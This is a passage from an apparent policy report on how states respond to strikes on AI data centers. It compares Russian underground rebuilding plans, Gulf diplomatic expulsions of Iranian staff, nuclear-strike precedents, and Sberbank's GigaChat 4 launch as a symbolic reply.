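The ministry's head, Maksut Shadayev, came closest to presenting construction as an answer to Ukraine. *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes him telling an industry forum, "It's clear that they need to dig in." He said he would rather see data centers go underground than abroad.

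Rostelecom's engineers treat the bunker as a last resort. A source at the company describes three levels of protection in Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). The first is a backup site holding copies of the data, the second is spreading computing over several distant places, and the third is building underground, which Rostelecom is discussing with the mining company Nornickel. Meduza's *Russian telecom operator Rostelecom proposes ‘doomsday’ backup data center to restore services* (2026) describes a proposal by Rostelecom executive Valery Yermakov for a center that would store such copies. Backups would probably help users more than a bunker, but they are hardly suited to a presidential opening ceremony.

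Putin's order is the hardest case to classify. It requires the government to approve a program of data center construction by the end of 2026, above all in Kemerovo, also called Kuzbass, and in Yakutia. A first progress report is due by 15 January 2027. Trapnell presents the order as following the Ukrainian attacks, and it was issued after them. But the Kremlin published it as a follow-up to Putin's trip to Vladivostok. The news site DV-ROSS dates that trip to 2–3 September, more than a month before the first strike on Yandex. It is unclear when officials drafted the item on data centers.

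Kemerovo's governor, Ilya Seredyuk, welcomed the order and said the region had already held talks with Sberbank and Yandex. A42.ru's *Владимир Путин одобрил идею строить дата-центры на разрезах в Кузбассе* (2026) reports that Putin approved Seredyuk's idea of building data centers in coal pits, but the passage it quotes from the order mentions neither pits nor building underground. Seredyuk's emphasis also changed. In October he listed protection among the advantages of a pit. On 26 November, in VSE42.ru's *Илья Середюк рассказал, зачем строить дата-центры в разрезах* (2026), he argued that the region could generate another 10 gigawatts by burning coal locally, and avoid losing 70% of the coal's price to the cost of shipping it 5,000 kilometers.

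Putin gave similar reasons that day at Sberbank's AI conference. Kommersant's *Путин предложил строить дата-центры по схеме ГЧП* (2026) quotes him asking for ways to build data centers fast and connect them directly to existing power stations. It also reports that the danger from abroad he warned about was foreign software that someone could switch off at the press of a button.

The coal program therefore does not count as announced rebuilding, because Putin did not present it as a response to the attack. Vesti.ru, the state broadcaster's news site, made that connection by following its report of the order with a reminder of the October strikes and Shadayev's advice to hide servers underground. When state media make the connection, a government gets some of the credit at home without making a boast that the attacker might want to disprove, and it can still deny that it was responding.

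### What Russia can replace

The strikes hit about a tenth of Russia's data center capacity. Most of the loss is recoverable, but Yandex has permanently lost some customer data. If the repairs to Yandex's sites take the full six months that market sources expect, they will end around April 2027, when the coal-region program will barely have begun.

Most of Russia's data centers are around Moscow and St. Petersburg, and Trapnell notes that electricity is running short around the capital. Rebuilding in the coal regions would ease that problem because they have power and land. Kemerovo, one of those regions, is also more than 3,000 kilometers from Ukraine, beyond the reach of most drones launched from there. But distance would not fully protect the site. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked an air base in Siberia's Irkutsk region, which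 is even farther away.

Officials and outside analysts disagree about the cost. Seredyuk told an energy forum that capital spending on data centers in old pits would be minimal, according to Vesti.ru. Eldar Murtazin, a Mobile Research Group analyst whom Trapnell cites, thinks a data center in a disused mine could cost two to five times as much as one on the surface. They may be talking about different kinds of site, since Kemerovo has both open pits and underground mines. An open pit is cheaper to use but has no roof to protect it from drones. Seredyuk also wants to cool the servers with groundwater, while Murtazin counts the cost of pumping it out.

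Even a deep bunker has weak points at the surface, where heat has to leave and power has to come in. Under the ministry's guidance, protective structures should therefore keep the cooling and power running along with the servers.

Chips are harder to replace than buildings. Yandex's three supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, a 2020 design that American export rules bar Nvidia from selling to Russia. Smugglers and middlemen can supply some, at a higher price and with long delays. Russia's AI industry was struggling to get enough chips and electricity even before the strikes, according to The Moscow Times. Russia could therefore keep a promise to restore email and maps, which run on ordinary servers, much more easily than a promise to restore its best AI computers.

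Announcing a rebuild is less likely to cause escalation if tight sanctions keep the state from getting AI chips, because an attacker worried about AI has little reason to bomb a hall without them. The danger grows if the chips arrive. An attacker that wants to do lasting harm might even let construction go ahead and strike after delivery, when it can destroy the chips, the one part the owner cannot replace.

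A pledge to rebuild a chip plant would depend even more on other countries. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, in peacetime and with American subsidies. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government could promise a new plant within weeks of the attack, but one or two elections might pass before it produced any chips. The attacker would also have years to pressure the suppliers, at less expense than a second missile strike.

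### Rebuilding in the Gulf

In the Gulf, the main promise to rebuild came from a foreign company, Amazon, which has committed to replacing the damaged equipment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Customers who have moved elsewhere may still not return, and the Council expects companies to ask for assurances that the disruption will not happen again. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google all run data centers in the area, and none of them can reasonably give such assurances while Iran is threatening more strikes. The sites have also become more expensive to insure.

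The UAE, by contrast, may scale back its largest project, the Stargate campus, which is reportedly under review. Its planners originally planned a ten-square-mile site. Splitting it into smaller sites would be sensible, because an attacker would have to find and hit each one, but it would be a poor symbol. Any reduction would let Tehran claim that its threat against the campus had worked, even if the engineers had good reasons for making it.

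Russia and the UAE have opposite weaknesses. The Russian government can order a program and get state-controlled companies such as Rostelecom and Sberbank to carry it out, but it cannot easily buy the chips. The UAE has money and a route to American chips through its partnership with Washington, but it needs foreign firms to accept the risk. If a state in the UAE's position were attacked, its pledge to rebuild would be more believable if it announced the pledge jointly with the foreign firm and offered something the firm lacked, such as air defenses for the site or help with the insurance bill.

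### Rebuilt sites and second strikes

The closest precedents for an attack meant to remove a capability are strikes on nuclear facilities. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Iranian jets had slightly damaged the complex the previous September, but the project had survived. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said the reactor would have produced nuclear weapons and that Israel would destroy any replacement built for the same purpose.

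Iraq wanted to rebuild the Osirak reactor, Saudi Arabia offered to pay, and France was willing to negotiate. But France wanted tighter controls and fuel less suited to weapons, Iraq was spending heavily on its war with Iran, and the negotiations failed. Israel never had to decide whether to carry out its threat to strike again. The case shows that a state can talk about rebuilding for years without being attacked again, at least while the site remains in ruins.

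Iraq's secret response was more dangerous. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that before the raid Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to make a bomb without a firm program to build one. Afterward Saddam Hussein started a secret program using a different method, uranium enrichment. Foreign governments missed most of it until after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors found and dismantled it. An attack on an AI project could have a similar effect. If rebuilding openly invites another attack, a determined government has a reason to rebuild secretly, which is easier with servers than with a reactor because they can be spread among ordinary buildings.

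Syria did the opposite. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Syria said as little as possible about the attack, demolished the remains within about five weeks, and put up a different building on the site. Israel did not bomb it again. If an attacker wants to stop a capability, visibly giving it up is the surest way to remove the motive for another strike. Syria could do this because it had never told its people that the reactor existed, so they did not notice the loss. Yandex's users, by contrast, would notice if the company replaced a data center with something else.

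Several times, Iran has promised to rebuild and then been attacked again. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where technicians assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed sabotage, and in September its nuclear chief announced a larger hall inside the mountains nearby. The following April, before the new hall was ready, a second explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges running in the existing underground plant. Iran blamed Israel and responded by enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

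The Crimean bridge is the clearest example outside the nuclear field of a repaired site being attacked again. Repair crews finished in the spring of 2023, and in July Ukrainian naval drones hit the bridge again. Ukraine attacked it a third time in June 2025, with explosives fixed to its underwater supports. Ukraine wanted to cut a route that supplied Russian troops, so each repair gave it a reason to attack again. Because the two countries were at war, a second attack had few additional political consequences.

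These cases are too few to estimate the probability of a second attack, and cases in which a state rebuilt quietly and was not attacked again are less likely to become famous. They do suggest that attackers respond more to restored capability than to announcements. Israel did not strike again at a reactor that Iraq talked about rebuilding but never did, or at a site that Syria had cleared, while Ukraine repeatedly attacked a bridge that carried traffic.

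### Was rebuilding a reason for the war of 2026?

Iran's pledges to rebuild after the June 2025 bombing may have mattered even though little rebuilding followed. On the day the ceasefire began, the head of Iran's nuclear agency said the agency had planned in advance how to restore the program. In July the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Fox News that the damage was severe but that Iran could not give up enrichment, which he called a matter of national pride. Trump replied online that the United States would strike again if necessary. In November President Masoud Pezeshkian visited the nuclear agency and promised to rebuild with greater strength, adding that the work served people's health and other civilian needs. At the end of December, standing beside Israel's prime minister, Trump said he had heard that Iran was trying to build up again and that, if so, the United States would "knock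 them down."

In the video announcing the attack of 28 February 2026, Trump justified the war partly by saying that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program. He also cited Iran's long-range missiles and decades of attacks on Americans, and he urged Iranians to take over their government.

There is little evidence that Iran had rebuilt much. Satellite pictures from the previous winter showed new roofs over two damaged buildings, at Natanz and Isfahan, and outside analysts thought Iran probably wanted to see what it could salvage without being watched. In March the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, wrote in testimony to the Senate that Iran had made no effort to restore its enrichment capability since the bombing. If she was right, Iran suffered much of the harm that rebuilding would have brought without regaining that capability.

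The pledges made Trump's accusation easier to believe, though they may have made no difference, since the United States and Israel were watching the sites anyway and had other reasons to attack. A roof over a ruined building could be for repair, salvage or protection from the rain, but it looks more like a repair when the country's president has promised one. A state that fears a second attack should therefore avoid promising more than it intends to build, even though an inflated promise has no immediate downside and sounds better at home.

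### Going underground as a deadline

Because a hardened site is more difficult to attack, plans to harden one can tempt an enemy to attack before the work is finished. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned of a "zone of immunity", the point at which Iran's nuclear plants would be so well protected that an Israeli attack could no longer stop them. An attacker that thinks this way has to act before that point. Timing also affected the Osirak raid, because Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up, when bombing it would not risk spreading radioactive material.

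Depth does not always protect a site. Iran built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, and in June 2025 American bombers dropped their heaviest penetrating bombs on it. Ukraine has no comparable weapon, so a Russian data center in a mine would be much safer from Ukraine than Fordow was from the United States. The mine would offer less protection against a stronger enemy, which might also conclude that the computers inside were doing something important, because companies don't normally spend several times the usual price to protect an ordinary service such as a taxi app.

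A government can reduce this danger by hardening the site gradually and saying little about it, but then it gives up the domestic appeal of an announcement. It could instead announce that it is protecting hospital records and payment systems, which few attackers would admit to wanting to destroy, without mentioning AI computing. That helps only if the site isn't also protecting AI computing, because an attacker with spies or good satellite pictures may find out what the builders are putting underground.

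Moving a site away from cities is less provocative than burying it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the MAIM scheme, want states to put large AI data centers in remote places so that an attack on one endangers fewer people. Kemerovo and Yakutia fit that advice better than a Kyiv office building does. But an attacker may also have fewer qualms about striking a remote site. Hendrycks and colleagues partly intend this, but it doesn't reassure the site's owner.

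### Inspections and civilian-only pledges

If a struck state promises that the new site will run only civilian services, a worried attacker has no reason to take its word. Letting in inspectors might provide better evidence, though nuclear cases give only limited support for this. Israel bombed Osirak even though the reactor was under IAEA inspection, because Begin's government did not trust the inspectors to catch Iraq in time. After June 2025, Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, so they could not check Pezeshkian's statements about health care.

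Data centers are harder to inspect than reactors in one respect. A reactor's design and fuel reveal a lot about what it can produce, but the same AI chips can run a chatbot or train a military model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been used to train. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the owner would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then take a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the record. Snapshots from an undeclared run would not match. The method needs chips with suitable security features and an accurate count of them, so rebuilding would be a good time to introduce it, since this would be easier in a new building than in an old one.

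A simpler arrangement would leave out the AI chips. Banking, maps and email run well on ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to training a large model. A government could restore these services at the old site, invite inspectors to open the racks, and postpone the supercomputer or put it elsewhere under separate rules. The attacker would then have much less reason to attack again, and most citizens would get back the services they had missed.

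Suppliers could help enforce such a bargain, as France tried to do when it offered Iraq less dangerous fuel. A country that sells chips can make inspections a condition of delivery and stop supplying spare parts if the owner breaks the terms. The UAE might accept this, since its AI plans already depend on American approval. Russia almost certainly would not let in inspectors chosen by the countries that sanction it, let alone by Ukraine.

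Domestic opinion is the main obstacle to accepting limits on the rebuilt site. Nationalists will point out that a president who promises to rebuild and then accepts foreign inspectors, or leaves out the best computers, has let the attacker decide what the country may own. The government might do better to get something in return, such as a public commitment by the attacker not to strike inspected sites, and to announce the limits and the commitment together.

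## Expelling diplomats and closing embassies

A government can expel the attacker's diplomats on the day of the attack, while opening a new data center would take years. Expelling them requires no weapons or foreign suppliers and injures nobody. The attacker usually expels diplomats in return.

### What the law allows

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty that nearly every state has joined, protects diplomats from arrest and trial. A host country therefore cannot imprison a diplomat it catches spying, but Article 9 lets it declare the diplomat *persona non grata*, or unwelcome, at any time and without giving reasons. The diplomat's government must then recall the person or end their work at the embassy. If it refuses or takes too long, the host can stop recognizing the person as a diplomat.

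Expelling diplomats is a form of retorsion, meaning an unfriendly but lawful act, and so is expelling diplomats in response. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a government doesn't have to give reasons for an expulsion, so it can expel the diplomats of a state it suspects of sabotage even when its evidence is too secret to publish. Its own public will still want to know what that state did.

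A government whose diplomats are expelled can normally send replacements. The host can prevent this under Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which lets it limit the whole mission to a size it considers "reasonable and normal". Diplomatic responses range from expelling one officer to breaking off relations entirely.

| Step | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expel a few attachés | Removes specialists and leaves the ambassador in place | Qatar, 2026 |
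| Expel a large group | Disrupts the embassy's work, including any spying | Britain, 2018 |
| Cap the embassy's size | Abolishes posts | Czech Republic, 2021 |
| Close one of the attacker's consulates | Ends its services in one region | United States, 2018 |
| Recall one's own ambassador | Leaves a deputy in charge | Pakistan, 2024 |
| Close one's own embassy | Ends daily contact in the attacker's capital | UAE, 2026 |
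| Break off relations | Closes both embassies | Bahrain, 2016 |

A struck state that recalls its ambassador or closes its embassy in the attacking state brings home its own diplomats and removes none of the attacker's, although either step sounds more severe than expelling an attaché.

### The Gulf states and Iran

The UAE acted first and took the strongest measures. On 1 March 2026, the day drones hit Amazon's data centers, it closed its embassy in Tehran and withdrew its ambassador and the rest of the mission. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Announces Closure of Embassy in Tehran and Withdrawal of Ambassador* (2026) condemns attacks on homes, airports, ports and service facilities, but does not mention data centers. The closure was a response to the whole bombardment, which by then had killed four people in the Gulf, according to RTHK's *UAE closes embassy in Iran after attacks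 on Gulf* (2026). The UAE may also have wanted its staff out of a country that American and Israeli aircraft were bombing.

Qatar waited until 18 March and did less, giving Iran's military and security attachés and their staff 24 hours to leave. According to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Declares Iranian Embassy Military, Security Attaches "Persona Non Grata"* (2026), an official delivered the order to Iran's ambassador, whom Qatar did not expel. The ministry also promised "additional measures" if the attacks continued.

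Three days later Saudi Arabia expelled Iran's military attaché, his assistant and three other staff members, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia expels Iranian military staff, condemns ‘blatant’ attacks*. On 3 June Kuwait demanded that two Iranian embassy staff leave, after an Iranian attack on its airport killed one person and injured dozens. Kuwait also decided to reduce the size of Iran's embassy, according to L'Orient Today's *Kuwait demands two Iran embassy staff leave after deadly attack* (2026).

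Bahrain had no Iranian diplomats to expel, because it had broken off relations in January 2016. It took its complaint to the UN Security Council instead. According to a United Nations transcript, its foreign minister said Iran had fired on Bahrain again despite agreeing on 17 June to stop fighting permanently.

None of these steps stopped the attacks. On 24 March, AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported a new disruption in Bahrain, where Amazon said the cloud hosted more than 85% of the government's computing. But Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign, which its neighbors could not have ended by expelling attachés.

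At least two of the Gulf governments reportedly also used force. Two days after the UAE closed its embassy, Axios' *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads* (2026) reported that the country was considering an attack on Iran. In May, press reports said it had secretly carried out attacks. The Independent's *How the UAE carried out secret military attacks on Iran* (2026) lists an early April strike on a refinery on Iran's Lavan Island, to which Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at the UAE and Kuwait. H.A. Hellyer, quoted in RUSI's *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran* (2026), noted that Abu Dhabi had not confirmed any strikes.

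Saudi Arabia seems to have done much the same. Western and Iranian officials told Reuters, in a report carried by Ynet, that the Saudi Air Force had bombed Iran in late March without announcing it. One Western official called the raids "mirror attacks", according to Harici's *Saudi Arabia carried out covert strikes on Iran in late March*. If these accounts are right, the kingdom publicly expelled five people and secretly bombed Iran within about ten days, so its leaders evidently thought the expulsions were not enough.

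The secret strikes make it hard to tell how Iran would have treated a neighbor that only expelled diplomats. Iran's stated reasons for its attacks offer a small clue. It tied its April attacks to the refinery, and an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) says Iran fired on Bahrain and Kuwait in late June in response to American airstrikes. Iran did not cite the loss of its attachés in either case.

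The UAE also used up most of its diplomatic options by closing its embassy in Tehran on the second day of the war, whereas Qatar kept more of its options available. When the UAE reported two more Iranian missiles in August, it had no staff left in Tehran to withdraw, and it suspended trade and financial dealings with Iran.

### The Vrbětice explosions

The Czech case is a closer parallel to a peacetime attack on a data center, because the attack destroyed property on Czech soil when the country was not at war with Russia. In October and December 2014, explosions wrecked two ammunition warehouses at Vrbětice, in the east of the country. The first killed two Czechs. More than six years later, Czech investigators blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

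According to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Crisis in Czech-Russian Relations Seven Years after the Explosions in Vrbětice* (2021), Czech intelligence believed the munitions were bound for Bulgaria and then for Ukraine and other places. The Bulgarian company that owned them denies this. Police identified two GRU officers whom Britain had already accused of poisoning the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. Russia denied any part in the explosions.

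| 2021 | Step | Who had to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Prague announces the expulsion of alleged Russian spies and gives them 48 hours | 18 Russian embassy staff |
| 18 April | Moscow gives Czech embassy staff 24 hours | 20 Czechs, of whom 16 were diplomats |
| 22 April | Prague caps Russia's embassy at the size of its own in Moscow | 63 more Russian embassy staff, by the end of May |
| May | Moscow limits the number of Russian citizens the Czech missions may employ to 19 | Most of about 110 local employees |

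The first exchange of expulsions hurt the Czech Republic more than Russia, though the numbers were nearly equal. Russia had the largest foreign embassy in Prague and could carry on without 18 people. The Czech embassy in Moscow was much smaller, and Prague said the loss of 20 had "effectively paralyzed" it, the German broadcaster DW reported. PISM counted five remaining diplomats, while the Czech foreign ministry counted seven.

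Prague demanded that Russia let its expelled staff return by midday on 22 April. The deadline passed, and Russia's foreign ministry told the Czech ambassador that it was switching to "strict parity" in staff numbers, according to Brno Daily's *Czech Republic Expels 63 More Russian Diplomats*. Parity suited Prague because Russia had far more staff to withdraw. Each embassy could now have seven diplomats and 25 administrative and technical staff, a limit that the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Czechia will reduce and cap the number of Russian embassy workers* (2021) bases on Article 11.

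Altogether, Prague ordered out 81 Russians and Moscow ordered out 20 Czechs. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Russia complies with Czech demands* (2021) confirms that Russia met the deadline. Russia also put the Czech Republic on a new list of "unfriendly" states, which at first included only one other country, the United States. The limit on local employees came with that list and exploited Russia's lower reliance on local staff, since its embassy in Prague employed only 15 to 20 Czechs.

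At home, most of the opposition supported the government, though the Communists criticized it. Interior Minister Jan Hamáček said that the expulsions had broken up two Russian spy stations, which gave the public a concrete result. But Moscow's retaliation increased the demand for a harsher response. Some opposition parties accused the government of being too lenient, and a Senate committee proposed leaving Russia with only its ambassador in Prague. With elections due in October, Prime Minister Andrej Babiš could hardly ignore these demands. "We are not talking about escalation," he said when he announced the cap.

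The step that cost Russia the most was the Czech government's decision to bar Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, from bidding to expand the Dukovany nuclear power plant. Expulsions alone would have cost Russia much less, so the response to Vrbětice was only partly symbolic.

Russia retaliated only by expelling embassy staff and restricting embassy hiring, and the dispute never came close to armed conflict. But by 2021 Russia had little reason to attack Vrbětice again. If the Czech account is correct, the explosions had destroyed the weapons the GRU wanted to stop, whereas a rebuilt AI cluster could invite another attack. Prague was also responding years after the explosions, and a government responding to an attack still under way would have angrier citizens and much less time.

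### When allies join in

A small expulsion becomes more impressive if other countries copy it. After someone poisoned Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018, Britain blamed Russia and expelled 23 Russians it called undeclared intelligence officers. Russia expelled the same number of Britons, according to Guernsey Press' *UK allies expel dozens of Russian diplomats over Salisbury nerve agent attack* (2018).

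The United States at first only expressed support, with the White House calling the British expulsions "a just response" in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on the United Kingdom's Decision*. On 26 March the United States expelled 60 Russians and ordered Russia's consulate in Seattle to close, and many other governments acted the same day. CTV News lists 13 expulsions by Ukraine and four each by Germany, France, Poland and Canada. By the next day the US State Department had counted 151 expulsions by 27 countries and NATO, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

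Britain got a response more than six times as large as its own, and most participants gave up little. Some had their own grievances. Germany, for example, said it was also responding to cyberattacks on its government networks, which it thought Russia had probably carried out.

Russia also retaliated against the allies. It expelled 60 Americans and closed the US consulate in St. Petersburg. The World's *Russia expels 60 US diplomats, orders consulate closed* (2018) describes this as precisely mirroring the Western measures and as a sign that Moscow did not want to escalate. According to New Straits Times (2018), however, the closures were unequal, because the St. Petersburg consulate was bigger than the Russian consulate the US had closed in Seattle and much more important to relations.

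The reaction in St. Petersburg suggests that such gestures get a mixed public response. Some people outside the consulate cheered, and a retiree told reporters that nobody would put Russia on its knees. Others worried about getting visas, according to Truthdig's *Russia Ramps Up Diplomatic Clash, Expels More U.K. Diplomats*. Russia then told Britain to cut more than 50 further staff, DW reported, so the allies' support for Britain led to a second round of British losses.

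In 2026 the UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait acted separately, taking four different steps on four dates spread over three months. A joint announcement in the first week would have made a stronger impression, though Iran would probably have kept firing.

### An answer that came seven months late

On 29 December 2016, President Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and closed two Russian-owned country estates in response to Russian hacking during that year's presidential election and the harassment of American diplomats. Russia's foreign minister publicly recommended expelling 35 Americans, but on 30 December President Putin declined and invited the children of American diplomats to a holiday party at the Kremlin. President-elect Donald Trump, who had promised better relations with Russia, praised Putin's decision.

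In July 2017 Congress passed a law tightening sanctions on Russia, and Moscow ordered the United States to cut its staff in Russia to 455, the number Moscow said it had in the United States. Putin said that 755 people would have to stop work. Many were Russians who worked for the embassy and consulates. Washington then closed Russia's consulate in San Francisco and two other Russian offices.

A state that expels an attacker's diplomats should not assume the matter is over because the attacker does not respond at first. Putin waited while he hoped for a friendlier American president, and acted once that hope had faded. The delay also let him make his response much larger, but he still only ordered a cut in embassy staff, and the Americans answered by closing Russian diplomatic offices.

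### Why the exchange usually stays diplomatic

Both sides can expel diplomats and count how many each has expelled, which gives expulsions the quality Schelling admired in a well-matched reprisal. Expulsions also have a natural limit, because there is no one left to expel once an embassy is empty, whereas a state that trades missile strikes can always find another target.

Rivals other than Russia have behaved in the same way. In July 2020 the United States accused China's consulate in Houston of spying and ordered it to close. Three days later China ordered the American consulate in Chengdu to close, and the exchange ended there. This is encouraging for a dispute over AI, since the United States and China are the most likely parties to one. But the exchange did not follow a physical attack, and well-known disputes are a poor sample for estimating how often expulsions draw a reply.

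Mass expulsions can also disrupt the attacker's spying. In October 2024 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said that European countries had expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that most of them were spies. Russia had responded partly by hiring criminals and other proxies. A state that expels intelligence officers who were scouting its data centers may gain some time, but it should expect the attacker to look for helpers who are harder to trace.

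Closing an embassy, unlike expelling an attaché, may lead the attacker to expect a military strike, because governments often withdraw their diplomats before they go to war. In the UAE's case, that expectation would have been reasonable. A government that plans no strike should say so, and leaving a few diplomats behind would make the statement easier to believe.

### After a visible fire

Expelling diplomats meets most of the public's likely demands. It is easy to see, it identifies the attacker, and the government can link it to the data center when announcing it. It is least likely to satisfy the demand that the attacker suffer harm. People who have watched a building burn may not feel that sending a few officials home is enough punishment, and nationalists will say it is not. Expelling a junior cultural officer would look like a formality, so the government can make a stronger case by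 choosing suspected spies, as London and Prague did, and explaining what they had been doing.

In many of the conflicts where expelling diplomats or closing embassies might be useful, the two states already have no diplomatic ties. Ukraine cut ties with Russia on the day of the 2022 invasion, so neither could expel the other's diplomats when they bombed each other's data centers in 2026. The United States, where Amazon is based, has had no embassy in Tehran since 1980. Strikes in 2026 damaged data centers in Ukraine, Russia, the UAE and Bahrain, and of these four states only the UAE still had diplomatic ties with its attacker at the time.

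### Who is left to talk

Diplomats are useful in a crisis because they can pass on a warning, explain an accident or ask whether the other side has finished attacking. They can also report what they see, such as ministries working through the night. The political scientist Tara Maller argued in *Diplomacy Derailed* (2010) that governments lose information and influence when they cut diplomatic ties, which can weaken their other sanctions. A state that has been attacked needs that information and influence most when it fears a second attack.

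Closing an embassy does not end all contact. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, and it carried messages between the two governments after the killing of Soleimani. The UAE also kept talking to Iran. By August 2026 it had quietly rebuilt some of its ties, according to The Irish Times' *The United Arab Emirates’ delicate balancing act* (2026), though it suspended trade later that month. *Iran and the UAE meet in New Delhi* (Morganbesser, 2026) describes their highest-level meeting since the war began, at a September summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. In November their foreign ministers spoke by telephone (Global Arab Network, *UAE Foreign Minister Receives Call from Iranian Counterpart*, 2026). But summits happen only on scheduled dates, and sending messages through an intermediary may take too long when missiles are on their way.

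Sending an ambassador back can mark the end of a crisis, as it did in January 2024 for Iran and Pakistan, which both wanted to reconcile quickly. But after Iranian protesters attacked Saudi missions, the UAE reduced its ties with Iran in 2016 in solidarity with Saudi Arabia, and its ambassador stayed away for six years, according to The News International's *UAE ambassador to return to Iran after six-year absence*. A state that wants to respond visibly and still be able to talk right afterward would do better to expel the military attaché and suspected spies and keep both ambassadors at their posts.

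## Releasing a new model or chip as an answer

A state that has been attacked can also respond by unveiling a new model, chip or system to show that the attack failed. The release injures nobody and doesn't break off diplomatic relations. It can come years before a rebuilt data center if engineers had something nearly ready when the attack happened. Otherwise, the release may take months, and by then people may no longer connect it with the attack.

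### What makes a release convincing

A state that answers an attack by announcing a new model or chip needs to have a real product. In June 2023, Iranian naval officers displayed a circuit board that they described as a product of quantum computing, and people online soon recognized it as an ordinary development board that anyone could buy for several hundred dollars. If journalists expose a fake like this just after an attack, the government looks dishonest as well as weak.

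The product also has to run on computers that survived the attack or that the state can use abroad. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working for weeks or months, but far fewer chips can run the finished model. A state that has lost its biggest cluster can therefore still launch a chatbot if someone kept a copy of the model's files elsewhere. It could rent chips in another country, but its rivals will then say that the achievement belongs partly to the chips' owner, who can also end the rental.

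As with any symbolic reply, people must connect the product with the attack. A president can make the link in a speech, or the developers can name the model after the destroyed site.

Outsiders also need to be able to test the new model or chip, because the public and the attacker both have reason to doubt the claims of a government that has just suffered an embarrassing loss. Engineers can take a chip apart, and anyone with access to a model can give it problems to solve. But the attacker will also see the results that reassure the public, which may alarm it.

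### GigaChat 4 at AI Journey

The closest direct case involves Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat family of AI models. Ukrainian drones hit its data center at Balakovo, on the Volga, on the night of 14 October. Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, calls the site Sberbank's largest data center, although the Associated Press described an AI hub still under construction. A senior Sberbank executive said no employees were hurt and all services were working normally, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper. But Business FM reported that users were complaining of failures on some platforms, including Sberbank's. The regional governor said a woman had died in the town.

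Six weeks later, on 26 November, Sberbank presented GigaChat 4 at AI Journey, its annual conference in Moscow. Vedomosti had reported three days earlier that the bank would unveil the largest Russian language model, and cited expert estimates that it cost 4 to 6 billion rubles (about $50 million to $70 million) to develop. Sberbank also launched a GigaChat 4 37B version and new image and video models, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026).

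GigaChat 4 works as an agent, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It plans the work, uses software tools, checks the result and corrects its mistakes. A press release in ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026) says the model can work in the background for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. In one test, it built a multiplayer simulation of an operating system and put it online after a single prompt.

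Sberbank compared it with four Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in Russian | 86 | 82 for Qwen 3.5 |
| General tasks | 87 | Tied for first with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Programming | 85 | None given |
| Combined score | In the leading group | 10 percentage points above GigaChat 3.5 |

According to Niaka's *Η Ρωσία ονειρεύεται την AI του μέλλοντος* (2026), Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said only that GigaChat was approaching the abilities of leading Chinese systems such as DeepSeek. He did not compare it with American models. CNews' launch-day account, *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), which came from the bank, was similarly modest, saying that the world's leading models could already work as agents and that a Russian one now could too. Sberbank was claiming to have caught up with some foreign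 competitors, and its press release did not mention the drones.

Putin came closer to the subject but did not address it directly. RIA Novosti, a state news agency, reported that he explained his warning about foreign software and the press of a button by saying that Russia's foreign partners had "simply left" and put its businesses in a difficult position, though listeners might have taken the warning as a reference to the October outages. Kommersant reported that he wanted Russia to control the security, quality and behavior of its own "sovereign" models, and to train them on Russian values so that foreign ones would not quietly shape people's thinking. He also called for effective protection of critical infrastructure, but Prime's *Путин на AI Journey* (2026) places that remark in a passage about avoiding excessive restrictions on AI.

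At the previous year's conference, before any drone had hit a Russian data center, Putin had already said that "critical dependence on foreign AI systems is unacceptable", according to Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Firstpost's *Russia’s uncomfortable advantage in the age of sanctions*, an enthusiastic article about that conference, presented Sberbank's models and robots as something that Western sanctions should have made impossible. Russians who had heard this story for years would naturally see another launch as an answer to sanctions.

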